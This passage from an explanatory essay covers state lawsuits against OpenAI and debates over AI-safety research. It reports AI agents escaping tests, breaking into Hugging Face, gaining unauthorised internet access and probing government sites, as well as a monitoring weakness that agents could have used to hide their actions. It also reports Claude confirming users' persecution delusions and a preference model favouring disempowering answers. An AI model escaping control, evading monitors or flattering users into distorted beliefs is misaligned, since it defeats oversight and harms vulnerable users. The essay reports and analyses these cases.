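A state can win penalties for a misleading claim without proving that it led to anyone's death. Damages are much harder to win because the state has to connect the company's conduct to injuries, and many of the people in these complaints were in danger before they used ChatGPT. Oregon's method of counting children avoids that difficulty in theory, but OpenAI can ask how a child who used ChatGPT for algebra was injured. Florida's claim that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline in minors has a similar gap. It relies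 heavily on an MIT study that recorded brain activity in 54 adults writing essays and didn't test for lasting decline.

**Opinion.** Courts generally let sellers boast. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 statement also exempts exaggerations that ordinary people don't take seriously, and the promise of a team of experts in your pocket is probably one of them. OpenAI can make a similar argument about its definition of safety, because a promise to enable good effects by mitigating bad ones sets no level of harm and implies that there will be bad effects. The vagueness that critics dislike in the labs' definitions is therefore useful to the labs in court. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is less vague, because "by default" describes how the product behaves when nobody changes the settings, which a court can check. The word "helps" still gives OpenAI some room, because a product can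 help keep teens safe without protecting all of them.

Florida also complains that the advertisements don't say ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can reply that a line beneath the chat box has long warned users of this. The Commission considers that small print may not correct a misleading headline, so the outcome may depend on whether a judge thinks people notice the advertisements or the warning.

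OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech in the shooting cases. One victim's widow answered that it can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence is stronger against an order about what ChatGPT may write than against a claim about advertising, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Essays about the company's mission and the future of humanity fall somewhere between. In a 2002 case about Nike, which had publicly denied mistreating factory workers, California's highest court ruled that a company's statements about its own conduct could count as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, so the ruling is a useful precedent for Bonta in California, but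 courts in other states don't have to follow it.

The deception theory is limited because a company can stop deceiving people without making its product any safer. If a court ordered a chatbot company to stop calling its product safe and to add a warning, the company could comply by editing some web pages, and the widower's chatbot would still end every reply with a question. This helps explain why the states add claims of nuisance, negligence or unfairness, under which a judge could order changes to the product itself. Those claims will probably be the hardest fought for the same reason.

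### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Florida's case is the oldest, but it spent the summer in a dispute over which court should hear it. On 2 July OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that the count on children's data depends on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of seeking delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The state said it was using the federal law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida's own act, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That decision did not address whether OpenAI had deceived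 anyone. Altman has also reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him personally.

| State | Harm at the centre of the suit | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Children and other users, later also escaped agents | Highlands County Circuit Court | Request for a temporary order, 28 September |
| Eight states | Children and other users, and escaped agents | A state court in each | Complaints filed, 14 October |
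| California | Escaped agents | San Francisco Superior Court | Complaint filed, 16 November |
| Oregon | Children | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Complaint filed, 17 November |

New Mexico's suit against Meta, another case that a state brought under its own law and kept out of federal court, is the closest guide to what a win might be worth. A jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, the state's maximum of $5,000 each. In August 2026 the state also won a $567 million order to address the public nuisance. Florida's maximum is twice as high, so the same number of violations there would cost OpenAI up to $750 million.

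## How AI safety researchers answer the criticism

The states are suing companies, but the critics also fault people who don't sell AI products. Many of those who warn about catastrophe work at universities and nonprofits, and they object to being treated as the industry's publicists. They answer that their worry predates the companies, that AI agents have now done some of what they warned about, that their field already studies everyday harm, and that the safety and ethics communities should work together.

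### Who warned first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website, they say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to scale up AI systems. These are their own accounts of private conversations, but according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers were also voicing concern about existential risk in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed.

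Several of the best-known people who warn about AI's dangers also have no chatbot to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award, is a professor in Montreal. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

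Some researchers have campaigned to shut down OpenAI's most advanced work, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. Researchers have interests of their own, since nonprofits need donors and authors want readers, but such a campaign would be an unlikely way to promote ChatGPT.

A company can still profit from an idea that other people had first. In July 2026 Anthropic used the worry in a commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI, which Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took as a hint that the technology might kill everyone. Critics were still arguing that year that such warnings are hype. They included Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Emily Bender, who made the argument to the BBC in May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,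 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The LessWrong post suggests two ways to test whether fear is a sales tactic. If it worked, every lab would use it, yet Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek don't. The post also lists xAI, which is an odd choice because Musk has warned about AI. Warnings would also peak when a company was raising money, yet Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a hopeful essay about AI, in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. The tests are sensible, but the evidence is thin. Labs could advertise differently even if fear works, just as Volvo sold cars on safety for decades while other makers sold speed. One hopeful essay doesn't establish a pattern, and Anthropic's commercial is a counterexample.

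Yudkowsky and Soares think the labs more often play the danger down than up. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in 2023, they say, the concerns he listed to Congress were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. They leave out that he also suggested in his testimony testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later. Still, he would hardly have listed children's safety if he had wanted to distract legislators from it.

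A commenter on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* thought Altman's conduct fits someone who stressed extinction while that brought OpenAI money and support, then played it down once that brought more. The post's author largely agreed, and had already written that companies no longer need doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did. So even some people who reject the hype theory in general accept that it may fit a particular company at a particular time.

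Altman compared Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model to selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. But Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic gave its partners $100 million worth of free use, and another $4 million to open-source security work. Companies often use free credits to win customers, so this could still have been marketing. But people with nothing to sell were alarmed too. Fortune reported that Bengio thought the model's abilities required urgent international cooperation.

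Cal Newport argues that if the labs believe their warnings, they should stop and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compares them to Ford publishing a slick paper warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Yudkowsky and Soares want the labs to stop, so this argument is a much bigger problem for the companies than for them.

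Newport has since leaned towards the view that the labs are sincere. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames their "ideological commitments to superintelligence" and calls for outside intervention. This is a different charge from cynical advertising, and perhaps a more worrying one, because people with an ideology generally believe what they say. Some other critics of the industry have also tired of the hype theory. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype but calls criticism focused on it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

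Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on whether it is true, so anyone who wants to know if it is true has to look at how the machines would behave. They're right, but most people can't examine a frontier model and have to decide how far to believe those who can, and a speaker's motive matters for that. The reply also doesn't answer the argument about consumer products, which never depended on the warnings being false.

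### Agents that got out of their tests

There are now examples of AI escaping human control, which a sceptic could fairly have asked for in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents and counts it as the second in three months.

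During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems so that it could find weaknesses before another model did. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to escape undetected by its monitors. It fixed what it had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

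METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI systems, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

Researchers had argued for years that a system pursuing a goal might take access its makers never meant to give it, and they can now point to cases. None of these cases came close to causing human extinction. The agents got out through badly configured and unpatched software, and people were able to stop them. An accident specialist such as Dobbe or Kroll might well see an ordinary failure at a company in a hurry. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a present harm, since the company had to deal with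 it.

The incidents are also evidence against the idea that danger is always good publicity. California alleges that OpenAI told the public about far fewer cases of losing control of its agents than it told investigators. If that is true, the company was understating the danger that critics say it advertises.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had interrupted its most important training twice, accepted a large computing bill for monitoring, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These costs are hard to reconcile with Ryan Calo's expectation that the response to extinction warnings would cost the industry very little.

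Consumer launches continued despite the pause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), its DevDay conference took place on 29 September, two days before training resumed. The pause applied to training and to the company's internal use of its most capable models, so it may have delayed future products but took nothing away from existing customers.

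OpenAI can fairly answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that agents with access to tools caused the trouble, so withdrawing a homework helper would not have helped contain it. But this also means that the costs, while good evidence that OpenAI takes escaping agents seriously, are almost no evidence of how it treats lonely or suicidal users, for whom it paused nothing that autumn.

OpenAI has acted much more slowly when the danger was how a chatbot talked to people than when it was a break-in. It left GPT-4o in the consumer version of ChatGPT for almost six months after Adam Raine's parents sued over his suicide. It is reasonable to act faster on clearer evidence, and a break-in leaves records, while the causes of a suicide are open to dispute. But this means a harm whose cause is hard to prove can go on longer, however many people it affects.

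Companies can also have several reasons for a costly decision. The newsletter *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs privately plan for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, which they expect to be a large cyberattack. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is accurate, the executives believe at least some of their own warnings. But the newsletter adds that they are briefing members of Congress now to shape the rules that would follow, which is roughly what critics of regulatory capture suspect.

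### What the field studies

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examine whether AI safety research is mostly about extinction, as both critics and enthusiasts tend to assume. They worry that this assumption drives away researchers who don't share the fear, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

"AI Safety for Everyone" reviews 383 academic papers, selected by reading through nearly 2,800 candidates. The candidates came from searching two databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and from following references in 11 influential papers. The review sorts the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its training data contain wrong labels. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour",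 and papers on existential risk made up only part of that group.

The review supports the claim that most published safety research isn't about extinction. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the field covers everyday harm, since a program that copes with mislabelled pictures does nothing for the widower. The closest of the eight categories to everyday harm is probably "system misspecification", in which designers misunderstand what a system is for, but the examples there are technical. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers tied to one application, which might well rule out a study of companion chatbots. They ran their search on 1 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing. Searching for "robust" also brings in papers by many engineers who may never have thought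 of themselves as safety researchers.

Research on real conversations is better evidence for this reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written a paper arguing that humanity might lose control of its future gradually, as AI replaces people in the economy and culture. In this case, at least, concern about catastrophe led researchers to study the harms of a product on sale.

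The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers separately rated four conditions that might make disempowerment worse: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability.

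| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had in fact become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk of relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
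| The same, in software development | Under 1% |

These rates are low, but 0.048 per cent of this sample is about 700 conversations in a single week. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of the conversations they studied, Claude told users who believed they were being persecuted that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others it wrote complete romantic messages for users, over 50 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send them. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

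Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. This is the same pressure that produced ChatGPT's flattering update, found this time by researchers at a different company who were looking for it.

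The study has clear limits, because Anthropic's models judged Anthropic's product and the check against human raters was lenient. The agreement rate of over 95 per cent counted any two ratings within one step of each other on a four-step scale. In the rated conversations, the problem seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released new models. The researchers don't claim that the models caused this, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

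The widower would probably count as moderately dependent on the study's scale, the level for users who have difficulty functioning without the AI and are distressed when it is unavailable. But the researchers treat dependence as a risk factor for harm, not as harm in itself. They also looked at each conversation separately, so his eight months would have appeared as a few hundred mostly pleasant evening conversations.

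One paper isn't enough to show that labs routinely study such harm and publish what they find. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review of research papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about appearances. That is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't cover Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues published unflattering results about Claude, which suggests that Anthropic allowed more at the time. They don't report what rate, if any, would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model.

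### One field or two

Another reply is that researchers on both sides study overlapping problems and should stop quarrelling. Andrew Critch and David Krueger made a version of this argument in their agenda for preventing extinction, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They thought many of its principles had "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics" that could lead to useful collaboration, though they acknowledged neglecting many other safety and social issues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to define AI safety as all harm reduction also supports this view.

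Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They also used the keywords to label each paper: about 45 per cent were purely safety, 46 per cent were purely ethics, and 9.5 per cent used terms from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about half.

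The divide is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, including those they wrote together, so writing a safety paper jointly makes both people more likely to count as safety researchers. This builds in some agreement between collaborators. Also, 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record, but the published figures (83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 for safety researchers and 68.2 for ethics researchers) fit together exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the authors with mixed records or assigned them to a side.

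They also call the links between the communities fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they assigned the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. A few prolific people connect most academic networks, whatever the subject. Chains of five steps or fewer joined 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety and 15 per cent within ethics. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

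Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments for keeping AI safety and AI ethics separate but do not choose between them. Some ethics researchers say work on remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is hurting now, and so delays justice for them. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Bender objected in 2023 to calling the dispute a "schism" because the word implies that the two were once a single field.

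There is also a practical case for separate fields. Understanding what happened to the widower takes clinicians, long records of his conversations and the power to change a product's design, while containing an agent takes security engineers and control over the computers it runs on. Someone can be very good at one of these and unable to do the other. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference sessions for technical and social scientists, as well as shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to get past its refusals and to treat social groups fairly. The joint sessions seem harmless and perhaps useful, but a combined test could easily add to the public's confusion, since people already can't tell what a company means when it says a model passed.

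Cooperation on particular problems is more promising than a merger. Training a chatbot on what users approve of raises both a technical question about how to specify a goal and a question about how the product affects people. Sharma and colleagues needed both kinds of knowledge to study it, but they didn't need to agree on the probability of extinction.

### Criticism from inside

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI safety research comes from people who do it or depend on it. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that a few donors pay for most of the work, and that researchers, grant-makers and lab employees in London and the San Francisco area often live together, date one another and share offices. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings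 of models, said many academics used to view the field with the kind of suspicion "you have about someone who's trying to recruit you to their ...".

Safety researchers outside universities have told Krueger that they don't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. Speed matters to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But people who talk mainly to each other can mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who fear this has happened in work on "scheming", meaning AI that deceives its makers. They compare it to studies of ape language fifty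 years ago, when scientists badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into the animals' behavior.

Many of the researchers share friends and funders, which weakens their other replies somewhat. Hinton and Bengio sell nothing, which is a good reason to listen to them, but agreement within such a close group counts for less than it seems to. The same problem affects the outside checks on the 2026 incidents. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it began as a project of an organisation whose founder used to work at OpenAI. Those connections didn't stop METR and Redwood from publishing weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company would presumably have preferred to keep quiet, and few people without such connections have had the access or the skill to look. Psychiatrists and consumer advocates mostly have neither, which matters more for judging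 how a chatbot affects its user than for testing whether an agent can escape.
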